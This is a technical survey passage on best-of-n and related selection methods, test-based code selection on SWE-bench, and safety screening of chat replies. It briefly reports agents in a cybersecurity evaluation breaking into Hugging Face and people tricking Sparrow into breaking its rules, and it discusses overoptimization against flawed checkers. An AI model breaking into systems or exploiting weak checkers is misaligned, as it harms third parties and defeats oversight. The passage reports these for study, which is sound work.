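Soft best-of-n is one remedy for best-of-n's complete reliance on the top score. It draws and scores n candidates as usual, then picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). At λ = 0 all candidates are equally likely to be picked, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n.

In the earlier Canberra example, where best-of-4 released the wrong answer, Sydney, soft best-of-4 does better than both best-of-4 and a random pick if λ is small enough:

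| λ | Chance of releasing Sydney | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 4.25 |
| 0.5 | 41% | 4.8 |
| 1 | 52% | 4.5 |
| 2 | 67% | 3.6 |
| Best-of-4 | 100% | 1 |

The extra computation is negligible, but a soft rule sometimes releases an answer that the checker correctly scored low. At λ = 1, the system would tell about one user in 80 that the capital of Australia is Vienna. The developer also has to choose two settings, n and λ.

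Khalaf and colleagues propose Best-of-Poisson, which has only one parameter, μ. The system draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1, and runs best-of-n with that many candidates. Because μ can be any positive number, the developer can adjust the strength of selection more finely than by choosing a whole number of candidates. They show that, for a given average rank, Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence from the base model is within 0.007 nats of the smallest possible.

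But ordinary best-of-n comes very close to that minimum at moderate n. By their formulas, Best-of-Poisson with an average of 16 candidates releases answers with an average rank of 0.938 at a divergence of 1.777 nats. Best-of-n reaches the same average rank with about 15 candidates and 1.779 nats. The improvement is too small to matter, and Best-of-Poisson still releases the top-scoring candidate, so it can overoptimize in the same way as best-of-n.

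Khalaf and colleagues tune these methods with an algorithm called HedgeTune. It takes answers with both proxy and true scores and looks for the parameter value at which true quality peaks. The parameter is n for best-of-n, μ for Best-of-Poisson, and λ for soft best-of-n with a fixed n. In their demonstration, HedgeTune found the peak for all three methods, except in soft best-of-n when n was too small for any value of λ to reach it. Khalaf and colleagues report that this kind of tuning clearly beats standard best-of-n with very little extra computation.

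The benefit of tuning n depends on how bad the developer's choice would otherwise have been. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, stopping at the peak would have given accuracy almost 8 points higher than using 512 candidates. If accuracy is still rising at the largest n the developer can use, tuning doesn't improve it. Schweisthal and colleagues point out that HedgeTune also needs the true quality of every candidate it learns from. That is easy to get on GSM8K but expensive if people have to judge each answer.

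### A limit on how far selection can go

InferenceTimePessimism, the method that Huang and colleagues propose, separates two jobs that n does at once in best-of-n. Here n only sets how many candidates the system can look at, and a second number, β, limits how strongly it selects. The method works like this:

1. Draw n candidates and score them.
2. Find the cutoff c for which the average of max(score − c, 0)/β over the candidates is 1.
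3. Give each candidate the weight max(score − c, 0)/β. Candidates below the cutoff get a weight of 0.
4. Go through the candidates one by one, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and release the first one accepted. If the system accepts none, it falls back on a fresh draw (or, in one of the experiments, on best-of-n).

Suppose that scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 are equally common and β is 0.1. The cutoff is then 0.65, and the top two scores get weights of 2.5 and 1.5. The system releases an answer that scores 0.9 about 62% of the time and one that scores 0.8 about 38% of the time. Drawing thousands more candidates makes the cutoff more accurate but doesn't change those shares, whereas best-of-n would soon release only answers that score 0.9. If scores range from 0 to 1, the method can't make any answer in this example more than 3.5 times as likely as before, however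 rare the answer is.

Huang and colleagues prove that with the right β the method matches their lower bound up to a constant factor, and that its guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows. The right β depends on the coverage coefficient and the reward model's error, which a developer usually doesn't know. In practice, a developer chooses β by trying several values on problems with known answers.

The table gives relative changes in GSM8K accuracy, compared with a single answer. ArmoRM is a stronger reward model based on Llama 3 8B.

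| Base model | OASST, best-of-8,192 | OASST, InferenceTimePessimism | ArmoRM, best-of-8,192 | ArmoRM, InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.61% | +0.87% | +13.12% | +12.44% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.06% | +0.25% | +5.87% | +4.79% |
| Mistral 7B | −12.10% | +4.15% | +63.69% | +53.19% |
| Llama 3 3B | −4.35% | +5.20% | +30.49% | +29.66% |

With OASST, best-of-n lowered accuracy for every base model, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it slightly. The comparison favors InferenceTimePessimism, because Huang and colleagues used its best β but left n at 8,192 for best-of-n. When they tuned n as well, the two methods performed about equally. With ArmoRM, InferenceTimePessimism was somewhat less accurate than best-of-n, and the gap was largest for Mistral. For Mistral, changing the reward model helped far more than changing the selection rule. Best-of-n with ArmoRM raised accuracy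 by 64%, compared with 4% for InferenceTimePessimism with OASST.

### A penalty for unusual answers

Yu and colleagues argue that a general limit of this kind is too conservative, because it also holds back unusual answers that really are better. Their method, which they call caution, adjusts each candidate's score separately:

1. Have the base model write answers to a set of training problems. Nobody needs to mark them.
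2. Run those answers through the reward model and record its internal representation of each one at a chosen layer.
3. Train a small network, the predictor, to reproduce these representations.
4. For each new candidate, measure how far the predictor's output is from the reward model's actual representation.
5. Subtract a multiple of that error from the candidate's score, and release the candidate with the highest result.

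The predictor was trained only on typical answers, so its error should be large for unusual ones, where the reward model is also less reliable. This reverses a reinforcement learning technique that rewards an agent for exploring situations its predictor gets wrong. Each candidate needs two extra network passes, which take about as much compute as the original scoring, and the system can run them in parallel.

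On GSM8K, caution raised the peak from 79.3% to 82.6%, and accuracy at 512 candidates was still 81.1%. Yu and colleagues also tried the penalty alone, ignoring the reward model's score, and tested a predictor trained only on GSM8K on two other sets of problems. These are the results at 512 candidates:

| How the system picks | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST score | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
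| OASST score with penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty only | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

On both of the other sets, accuracy was higher without the OASST score. Even on GSM8K, adding the score to the penalty raised accuracy by less than a point. Much of caution's benefit therefore seems to come from choosing typical answers, which is more like majority voting than correcting a reward model. Majority voting is simpler, and it more than doubled accuracy in Hou's experiment on similar problems.

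The OASST reward model was still useful as a target for the predictor to imitate. When Yu and colleagues had the predictor imitate a random network instead, accuracy at 512 candidates never exceeded 74.9%. OASST's internal representations apparently contain information about typical mathematical answers that its final score doesn't use well.

Training the predictor doesn't require examples labelled with their true quality, but choosing the penalty's weight does. When the penalty had 20% of the total weight, accuracy at 512 candidates was 72.5%, barely better than with no penalty. At 80%, it was 81.0%. A developer without labelled examples would have to guess the weight. A heavy penalty will also tend to reject the best answer when that answer is unusual. This risk wouldn't show up on GSM8K because most of its problems have a standard solution.

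### Average quality or win rate

Huang and colleagues showed that best-of-n can be suboptimal. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) later proved that best-of-n is optimal when n is well chosen. The results don't contradict each other, because the two papers, both co-written by Adam Block, define success and error differently.

Huang and colleagues measure average true quality, while Sriraman and Block measure the win rate, the probability that a released answer is better than an ordinary answer from the base model, with ties counting as half a win. Sriraman and Block argue that for chat or creative writing, people only say which of two answers they prefer, so nobody observes a true numerical quality and it is unclear whether one exists.

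The two measures can rank the same systems differently. Suppose that the base model's answers always have a quality of 50 out of 100, and consider two invented selection rules:

| Rule | Released answers | Average quality | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 51 in 95% of cases, 0 in 5% | 48.5 | 95% |
| Y | 50 in 90% of cases, 100 in 10% | 55.0 | 55% |

Rule X wins almost every comparison but makes the average answer worse. In these comparisons, a disastrous answer counts as one loss, the same as one that is slightly less well written. A developer who worries mainly about rare, severe failures therefore has a reason to prefer average quality as the measure, if the quality scale gives those failures enough weight.

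Sriraman and Block also replace the mean squared error with a pairwise error, which measures how often the reward model's ranking of two base-model answers differs from their ranking by true quality. A disagreement about a tie counts as half an error. Multiplying every score by ten changes the squared error but not the pairwise error or the answer best-of-n selects, since best-of-n uses only the order of the scores.

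This helps explain why best-of-n does so well in Sriraman and Block's theory. The win rate, the pairwise error and the selection rule all depend only on how answers are ranked. InferenceTimePessimism uses the size of the scores, which the pairwise error doesn't constrain, and Sriraman and Block show that its win rate can be arbitrarily worse than that of a method they propose. However, a small pairwise error doesn't guarantee good average quality, because the few pairs the reward model gets wrong could be those that differ most in quality.

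Their measure of coverage is also less strict. It is the share of the comparator's probability that remains out of reach if no answer can become more than M times as likely as under the base model. In the earlier example with a one-in-a-million answer, the largest ratio was 1,000, but with M = 100 only 0.09% of that probability is out of reach. A very rare answer therefore matters only in proportion to how often the comparator writes it.

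The dispute makes no difference on GSM8K. If the released answers are right with probability a and the base model's with probability b, the win rate is ½ + (a − b)/2. An improvement from 70% to 80% accuracy, for example, gives a win rate of 55%. Any rule that maximises accuracy therefore also maximises the win rate, and vice versa. According to both papers, well-tuned best-of-n should be close to optimal for such problems, but performance can fall when n is too large. To prevent this, Sriraman and Block propose penalising candidates that are unlikely under the base model, and they prove that their method's performance doesn't decline as n grows.

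### Estimating a good n

The developer still needs a good n, which can't be determined from the score. Schweisthal and colleagues estimate n from records of past use, with only one marked answer per prompt. Their method doesn't need the base model's probabilities, so it also works for a model behind a restricted interface.

1. Collect past prompts, each with one answer from the base model and a record of whether that answer was right.
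2. For each prompt, draw a pool of new answers and score them. Nobody needs to mark these.
3. Use the pool to estimate the rank u of the marked answer. Best-of-n would make that answer about n·u^(n−1) times as likely, so this is its weight. For n = 16, an answer at rank 0.5 has a weight of 0.0005, and one at rank 0.99 has a weight of 13.8.
4. Predict the accuracy of best-of-n with a separate model that estimates how likely each winner in the pool is to be right.
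5. Correct the prediction with the marked answers. For each one, take the difference between the real result and the predicted one, multiply it by the weight, and average.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for n = 1, 2, 4 and so on, with the same pool.

If the prediction for n = 16 is 85% and the weighted differences average −6 points, the estimate is 79%. The correction removes the bias even when the prediction model is poor, and a good prediction model makes the estimate less noisy. For Gemma with OASST at n = 256, the average over many repetitions was off by 9.7 points without the correction and 0.8 points with it.

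Single estimates at large n are still very noisy. Best-of-256 almost always releases an answer from the top few percent, so lower-ranked marked answers contribute practically nothing to the estimate. Schweisthal and colleagues had 3,973 marked answers, but at n = 256 these carried about as much information as 25 equally weighted ones. The typical error was about 10 points for Gemma and 5.8 points for Qwen, several times larger than the 1.5-point loss the method was supposed to detect.

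Because of this noise, choosing the n with the highest estimate is risky, so Schweisthal and colleagues also tested a safer rule. For each n, it computes a lower confidence limit for the improvement over a single answer. It then chooses the n with the highest limit, or keeps n = 1 if no limit is above zero. The table shows the average change in test accuracy, in points, over 100 repetitions.

| Base model and checker | Always 256 | Highest estimate | Safer rule |
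|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, OASST | +4.23 | +4.51 | +3.98 |
| Llama, OASST | −0.51 | −0.09 | −0.05 |
| Qwen, OASST | −1.50 | −0.82 | −0.19 |
| Gemma, Skywork | +23.71 | +22.91 | +20.57 |
| Llama, Skywork | +15.92 | +15.07 | +14.12 |
| Qwen, Skywork | +3.11 | +2.91 | +2.23 |

For Qwen with OASST, choosing the highest estimate lowered accuracy in 73% of the repetitions, and the safer rule lowered it in 14%. With a good checker, the safer rule lost up to three points of accuracy because it often stopped too early.

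In theory, the safer rule should choose a harmful n at most about 5% of the time, but this guarantee requires many marked answers. When Schweisthal and colleagues let the rule consider 512 candidates as well, the share of harmful choices for Qwen rose from 14% to 33%. A developer with few marked answers can reduce the risk by excluding very large values of n.

The guarantee also covers only average accuracy. A new value of n that corrects 60 answers but makes 50 previously correct ones wrong counts as an improvement under the rule.

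## Code chosen by running tests

A program is easier to check than most answers because the checker can run it. In May 2025, Anthropic published a short account of how it combined tests with a learned score to raise the coding results of its new models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

### Anthropic's "high compute" scores

The benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a bug or missing feature and the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code. Each candidate is the result of a whole session in which the model runs commands and edits files. Anthropic describes one session by an earlier model that took 12 steps, and others that took more than 100.

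The high-compute method had three steps:

1. Run several attempts at each problem in parallel.
2. Discard any attempt that breaks the regression tests already visible in the project.
3. Release the remaining attempt that an internal scoring model rates highest.

Selection raised Opus 4's score from 72.5% to 79.4% and Sonnet 4's from 72.7% to 80.2%, removing about a quarter of each model's failures. Anthropic doesn't give the number of attempts, the pool hit rate or the separate effects of steps 2 and 3. Interconnects' *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code* calls the presentation arguably misleading because users couldn't get the version that produced the higher scores.

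Regression tests check that a change hasn't broken anything that worked before. A change that does nothing would pass all of them, so step 2 can't show whether an attempt fixes the bug, and the scoring model has to judge that. The benchmark then grades the released attempt with hidden tests, some of which fail until the bug is fixed. Anthropic states that its selection used no information from the hidden tests.

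### Faults in the hidden tests

The hidden tests are a proxy for true quality here, and many are faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One test imports a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One problem's description covers a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests cover three.

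About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. If models could solve none of them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, not far above Sonnet 4's 80.2%. But models do solve some of them, apparently from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems OpenAI considered almost impossible, and every model OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels it "Flawed".

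It is unclear how much this affects the gain from selection. The same tests graded both of a model's scores, so some of the faults cancel out in the comparison. But extra attempts give a model more chances to guess the name that a faulty test requires, and a scoring model trained on the original fix might rank that attempt higher. OpenAI probed later models than Claude 4, so its results don't answer this question.

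### Finding the right answer in a large pool

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) used models that are now outdated to study how the pool hit rate grows with the number of attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a related set of software problems, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt. With 250 attempts at each problem, at least one attempt succeeded on 56% of them. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

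The 56% comes from running the benchmark's own tests on every attempt. A developer with a new bug report doesn't have those tests, so a checker used in practice could fall well short of 56%. The study's mathematics experiment shows how large the shortfall can be. Llama 3 8B generated up to 10,000 answers to each of 128 problems from MATH, which is generally harder than GSM8K. Brown and colleagues then selected answers by majority vote, by reward model score, and by a vote weighted by those scores. The last column shows the method that improved most.

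| Answers per problem | Pool contains a right answer | Selected answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.9% | 40.50% |
| 10,000 | 98.44% | 41.41% |

Generating a hundred times as many answers produced a right answer for about 20 more problems, but the selection methods picked a right answer for only about one more. When right answers are rare, a majority vote picks a wrong one, and a reward model has to score a right answer above thousands of wrong ones.

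Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to GSM8K problems and judged more than 90% of it sound. The answers were therefore mostly not lucky guesses, and a better checker could have used the reasoning to identify them.

Problems also differ greatly in difficulty, so the pool hit rate grows more slowly with each added attempt. Iyengar (2026) calculates in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that the same Llama model solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer 96% of the time. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

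### How often a passing program is correct

Suppose 20% of the base model's candidate programs are correct. All the correct programs pass a set of tests, and so do 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, 200 correct programs and 80 of the 800 wrong ones pass, so 71% of the programs that pass are correct.

On a harder task, only 2% of the candidates might be correct. Then 20 correct programs pass along with 98 wrong ones, so only 17% of the accepted programs are correct, even though the tests are just as good.

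Both figures follow from Bayes' rule:

P(correct, given a pass) = tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

Here p is the share of candidates that are correct, t is the share of correct programs that pass, and f is the false acceptance rate. The rule is simpler in terms of odds:

odds after a pass = odds before × t/f

In the example, t/f is 10, so a pass changes the odds from 1:4 to 10:4 on the easier task and from 1:49 to 10:49 on the harder one.

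### Trying again until something passes

A system can keep generating programs until one passes the tests. This makes it more likely to release a program, but doesn't make that program more likely to be correct. Each attempt is independent of the earlier failures, so however many attempts it took, the program that passes is a random draw from all the programs that would pass. On the harder task, 17% of passing programs are correct.

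Iyengar gives an exact formula for this. If s = tp + f(1 − p) is the chance that one attempt passes, then

P(correct release within n attempts) = (1 − (1 − s)^n) × tp/s

The first factor is the chance that at least one attempt passes, and it rises towards 1. The second is the figure from Bayes' rule, which doesn't depend on n. For the harder task, the formula gives these results:

| Attempts allowed | Releases a correct program | Releases a wrong program | Releases nothing |
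|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 9.8% | 88.2% |
| 4 | 6.7% | 32.8% | 60.5% |
| 16 | 14.7% | 71.9% | 13.4% |
| 64 | 16.9% | 83.0% | 0.03% |

With 64 attempts, the pool contains a correct program 73% of the time, but the system releases a correct one only 17% of the time. Most of the extra attempts lead the system to release a wrong program when it would otherwise have released nothing.

The formula assumes the system picks at random among the programs that pass. A second checker, like Anthropic's scoring model, can do better if it can tell correct programs from wrong ones that pass the same tests.

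### Weaker models and incomplete tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on two sets of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests as the checker and the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to decide which programs were really correct. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task.

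For each model, they compared the share of correct programs among all those it wrote with the share among those that passed the tests. The second figure is the accuracy the model would reach with unlimited attempts. It was lower for weaker models, and often below the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model, so no number of attempts would have let the weaker model match GPT-4o.

The programs that wrongly passed the original tests often failed on inputs those tests left out. For a task that asks for the positive numbers in a list, a model's program converted decimals to whole numbers, which went unnoticed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Another program failed on an empty list, and a third was too slow on large inputs. Programs like these also followed naming and layout instructions less often than correct ones.

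Iyengar reports a result on HumanEval that seems to conflict with this. The false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong programs that pass the tests, was only 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% for GPT-4o. The ceiling depends instead on the share of passing programs that are correct. A weak model's wrong programs are probably often obviously broken, so few of them pass, but it writes so many that they can still make up a large share of the programs that pass.

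Both can be true if, for example, the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 87% of the time. With those false acceptance rates, 88% of the weak model's passing programs would be correct, compared with 96% of the strong model's. A developer who switches to a better base model has to measure the tests' false acceptance rate again, because the new model's mistakes may be harder to catch.

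### When more attempts do harm

Releasing a wrong program can be worse than releasing none, for instance when it puts a security flaw into a working product. Stroebl and colleagues therefore assigned a value of 1 to each correct release, a penalty to each wrong release, and 0 to no release. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct release, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the comparison, even if computing power was free. When the penalty was high enough, the best number was zero.

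A mixture of easy and hard tasks explains why there is a best number of attempts. In an equal mix of the two tasks from the Bayes example, most of the easy tasks have a passing program after a few attempts. Later passing programs come mainly from the hard tasks, where most programs that pass are wrong. The share of released programs that are correct therefore falls from 55% with one attempt to 44% with unlimited attempts. If a wrong program loses as much value as a correct one adds, the average net value peaks at three attempts and is negative by eight attempts.

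This study used short tasks, older models and tests written by people, so its numbers won't apply directly to current coding agents. The best number of attempts also varied between models. Wrong releases rose quickly with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but much more gradually for the Code Llama models.

### How a checker's errors limit the gain

A checker that gives a score lets the developer choose how strict to be, unlike a fixed set of tests. A higher threshold rejects more wrong answers but also more correct ones. The checker's ROC curve plots the share of correct answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted, across all thresholds. In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove that for a given question, this curve and the base model's accuracy fully determine how well selection works.

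As the threshold rises, both shares usually fall towards zero, and the limit on accuracy depends on their ratio at the strictest thresholds, which is the slope of the curve at the origin. Bayes' rule gives the limit, with this slope in place of t/f. If 20% of the base model's answers are correct, a slope of 10 gives a limit of 71%, and a slope of 100 gives 96%. If some correct answers score higher than every wrong one, accuracy can reach 100%.

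Best-of-n approaches the same limit as n grows. Under fairly weak assumptions, drawing answers until one passes a threshold is more accurate than best-of-n for the same average number of attempts. But the developer can't set the exact number of attempts in advance, and running them in parallel is harder.

Results from a few attempts per question can't show how high accuracy could go with more. Suppose that 20% of a model's answers are correct, and that two checkers each score half of the wrong answers below every correct one. Rejecting that half with either checker raises accuracy to 33%, at an average of 1.7 attempts per question. The first checker can't distinguish correct answers from the remaining wrong ones, so accuracy stays at 33% however many attempts the developer allows. The second separates them well at the highest scores, so accuracy could reach 96%.

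Dorner and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Even for curves of the usual concave shape, results that improve at a small budget could normally either stop improving or eventually become perfect as the budget grows. In one of their experiments, two checkers performed similarly on a GSM8K question with few attempts but diverged with more.

Measuring the checker's errors directly helps forecast accuracy with more attempts. Iyengar used 32 labelled attempts per problem to forecast accuracy with up to 8,192 attempts and a simulated checker. Forecasts from estimated error rates were off by 1.9 points on average, while a curve fitted to the early results was off by 7.6. On programming-contest problems with real tests, the two methods' errors were much closer, at 2.1 and 2.8 points.

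### Better tests raise the ceiling

One reply to Stroebl and colleagues is that the ceiling comes from the tests, so better tests would raise it. In the harder Bayes example, cutting the false acceptance rate from 10% to 1% raises the share of accepted programs that are correct from 17% to 67%, and cutting it to 0.1% raises the share to 95%. *T1* (2025) proves this point for a simple case in which a model gives a right and a wrong answer equally often. In that case, a checker that recognises wrong answers more reliably makes best-of-n more accurate for any n of at least 2.

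Stroebl and colleagues' own data support the reply, since most of the shortfall came from a subset of tasks with poor tests. They also argue that building accurate checkers should be a research field of its own. Formal mathematics already has proof checkers, which don't accept invalid proofs, so the ceiling doesn't apply there.

For ordinary software, stricter tests also tend to reject more correct programs, so their benefit depends on the ratio t/f. Suppose a new test suite lowers the false acceptance rate from 10% to 2% but also rejects half of the correct programs. The ratio rises from 10 to 25, and on the easier task 86% of accepted programs are correct instead of 71%. If the false acceptance rate had fallen only to 6%, the ratio would have dropped to about 8 and 68% of accepted programs would have been correct, a worse result than with the original tests.

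Tests often reject correct programs, even in well-known benchmarks. Brown and colleagues ran the tests for 122 programming-contest problems on solutions that the dataset lists as correct, and at least one solution failed for 35 of the problems. On SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had tests that gave different results when rerun on the same program.

A strict checker is especially harmful when there are few attempts to choose from. Iyengar studied a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, using a language model to judge the agent's changes. With one attempt per problem, the agent solved 32.5% of the problems without the judge, but only 25.1% when the system withheld changes that the judge rated below 0.5. The judge had rejected correct changes, and there was no second attempt to use instead. The best policy was no filter with one attempt, a lenient filter with two, and a stricter one with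 four or more.

As with ensembles of reward models, more checks help only if they catch different mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Taking a majority of nine judge calls instead of one changed accuracy on those problems by at most 0.3 points. On a set of science questions, where the judges' errors overlapped less, it raised accuracy by as much as 4.8 points. Tests could have the same weakness if the same model writes the program and the tests, because it may misread the task the same way both times.

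### Attempts that act before anyone checks them

Best-of-n discards every candidate but one, which is harmless when the candidates are only text. An agent that uses tools may send messages, buy things or change a database during an attempt, and rejecting the attempt afterwards doesn't undo these actions. In July 2026, for example, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face, as the evaluation group METR reported that August.

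More attempts then increase the risk, and even a perfect checker can't prevent this, because the harm happens before the checker makes its choice.

Isolation removes much of this risk for coding. Each attempt can work on its own copy of the project, without access to real accounts or the internet, and the developer applies only the selected change. The tests need isolation too, because running them means running the candidate's code. Iyengar isolated 80,403 programs by running each in a separate process.

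Other tasks are harder to isolate. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a checker that inspects the state of a computer after an agent has used it. Restoring that state from a saved copy of the machine is slow and takes a lot of storage, and repeating the agent's actions may not lead to the same result. The checker therefore only reads files and web pages, so several checks can run on the same machine without changing it. These checks don't reverse purchases or file deletions the agent has already made. Preventing those requires checking each action before the agent takes it.

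## Chat replies screened for safety and rule violations

A text-only chat reply does no harm until someone reads it, so a developer can still stop a bad one after the base model has written it. In 2022 Google and its sister company DeepMind each described a chatbot that chose among candidate replies using checkers trained on people's judgments of safety. Neither system is current, and more recent safety screens can instead block a reply without choosing another.

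### LaMDA's threshold and ranking

Google's chatbot was a family of dialogue models with up to 137 billion parameters, which Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, trained to serve as both base model and checker. After writing a reply, the model could estimate how likely human raters were to call it unsafe, sensible, specific or interesting. The system then chose a reply in three steps:

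1. Discard every candidate whose predicted safety falls below a threshold.
2. Score the rest as 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting).
3. Release the candidate with the highest score.

Suppose a user writes "I love Eurovision" and two candidates pass the threshold. "Me too" might have probabilities of 0.95, 0.10 and 0.05, for a score of 3.00. A reply that names a favourite song might have 0.85, 0.90 and 0.30, for a score of 3.75, and would win. Once a candidate has passed the threshold, its safety estimate no longer affects its ranking, so a reply that barely passed is at no disadvantage to one that is clearly safe.

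Using one model to generate and rate replies takes little extra compute, because it has already processed the reply and needs only a few more steps to rate it. But a checker that shares its parameters with the base model may miss the same problems the base model does.

Thoppilan and colleagues tested safety on 1,458 turns of conversation from people who had tried to provoke bad replies. A reply counted as safe if, for each safety objective, at least two of three raters found no violation.

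| 137B model | Safe | Sensible | Specific | Interesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 88.0% | 80.2% | 49.8% | 15.8% |
| After tuning for quality and safety | 94.6% | 92.8% | 77.1% | 23.2% |
| Final LaMDA, which also looks up sources | 95.2% | 92.3% | 79.0% | 25.7% |

Tuning for quality and safety cut unsafe replies from 12.0% to 5.4%, and the replies also became more sensible, specific and interesting. The last step cut unsafe replies by a further 0.6 points, or about nine replies, which could be chance. Increasing the model's size without tuning had helped much less, cutting unsafe replies from 15.2% with 2 billion parameters to 12.0% with the larger model.

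However, the second row reflects both selection and training. Thoppilan and colleagues also ran their safety and quality classifiers over 2.5 million turns of dialogue, kept the best 800,000, and trained the model on those. So some of the improvement probably came from the model writing fewer unsafe candidates, and the results don't separate this from the effect of discarding unsafe ones.

Screening replies with the classifiers leaves the base model as likely as before to write something unsafe. Using the same classifiers to select training dialogue changes what the model tends to write, but does not check individual replies.

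### Sparrow's combined score

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes Sparrow, DeepMind's chatbot. The motivation, according to DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022), was that chatbots can make up information, use discriminatory language or encourage unsafe behaviour. The researchers split good behaviour into written rules and asked raters about each rule separately.

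They trained a preference model on the results to predict which reply people would like better, and a rule model to predict whether a reply broke a rule. They used both to retrain the base model with reinforcement learning, and the finished system used them again to rerank eight candidate replies at each turn. Four of the candidates cited evidence from a web search and four did not, so reranking also determined whether the reply showed a source.

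The reranking score combined two estimates. The first was roughly the chance that people would prefer the reply to a typical one, calculated by comparing the reply's preference score with the average score in DeepMind's human data. The second was the rule model's estimate of whether the reply followed the rules.

A combined score lets an appealing reply make up for a higher risk. In this invented example, the score is simply the product of the two estimates:

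| Reply | Chance of being preferred | Chance of following the rules | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.475 |

The system would release A despite a 40% chance that it breaks a rule. With a threshold like LaMDA's, set at 0.9, it would release B instead.

A heavy enough penalty makes a combined score act almost like a threshold. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) scores each candidate as

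r − λ × max(c − d, 0)

where r is the reward, c the estimated harm, d the acceptable limit and λ the size of the penalty. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 10 and λ is 100. A candidate within the limit scores at least 0. A candidate that exceeds the limit by more than 0.1 loses more than 10 points, so it scores below 0 and can't win. This holds only if the pool contains a candidate within the limit, and it limits the checker's estimate of harm, which may differ from the real harm.

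With ten candidates, the method gave safe responses more than 90% of the time, compared with 60% for Safe RLHF, an earlier training method. The base model had its own safety training, so this comparison doesn't show the effect of selection alone.

DeepMind tested Sparrow by asking people to trick it into breaking its rules, and they succeeded 8% of the time. The original dialogue model broke the rules roughly three times as often, according to a DeepMind statement quoted in Praxis' *Safer Chatbot for Responsible AI*. That difference reflects both reinforcement learning and reranking, so it doesn't show how much reranking contributed. Compliance didn't improve for every rule. On factual questions, Sparrow's evidence supported its reply 78% of the time. The Decoder reported that DeepMind described Sparrow as a research model and proof of concept.

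### Blocking a reply without choosing another

*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which one filter checks the user's prompt, the language model writes a reply, and a second filter checks the reply before anyone sees it. The filters have to run quickly and use little compute, so they can't follow long chains of reasoning or work out detailed consequences, while the model may use much more compute to write its reply.

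*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's system for screening prompts and replies. Researchers wrote a "constitution" of allowed and forbidden content and used it to train one classifier for prompts and another for replies. The reply classifier checks the text as the model writes it, so the system can stop a reply partway through. The published tests centre on chemical weapons.

Reranking is hard to combine with showing a reply as the model writes it. With eight candidates, the system has to finish and score them all before the user can see the first word of the chosen one. It also has to generate about eight times as much text, whereas Anthropic's classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model.

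Blocking also lets the system withhold a reply when everything the model would write is harmful, but it causes some harmless conversations to end in a refusal. On a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's Claude.ai service, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. At that rate, a service with 10 million conversations a day would refuse about 38,000 more of them.

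A developer could combine the two methods by generating a new reply whenever one is blocked. This has the same problem as the code example, where more attempts meant more chances for a bad candidate to pass the checker.

### What selection alone ensures

However bad the checker is, selection can make harmful replies at most n times as likely, as explained earlier. The limit is slightly tighter if each of the n candidates is harmful with probability p, independently of the others:

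P(harmful release) ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^n ≤ np

The second step holds because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances. This is true even if the events are dependent, so the np limit also applies to candidates from beam search or any other method that doesn't draw them independently.

A perfect checker that must release one of n candidates releases a harmful reply only when all n are harmful, which happens with probability p^n. The worst possible checker releases a harmful reply whenever at least one candidate is harmful, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, the upper limit.

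With eight candidates, the limits are:

| Chance that one candidate is harmful | Perfect checker | Worst possible checker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | practically 0 | 0.8% |
| 1% | practically 0 | 7.7% |
| 10% | 0.000001% | 57% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| 90% | 43% | practically 100% |

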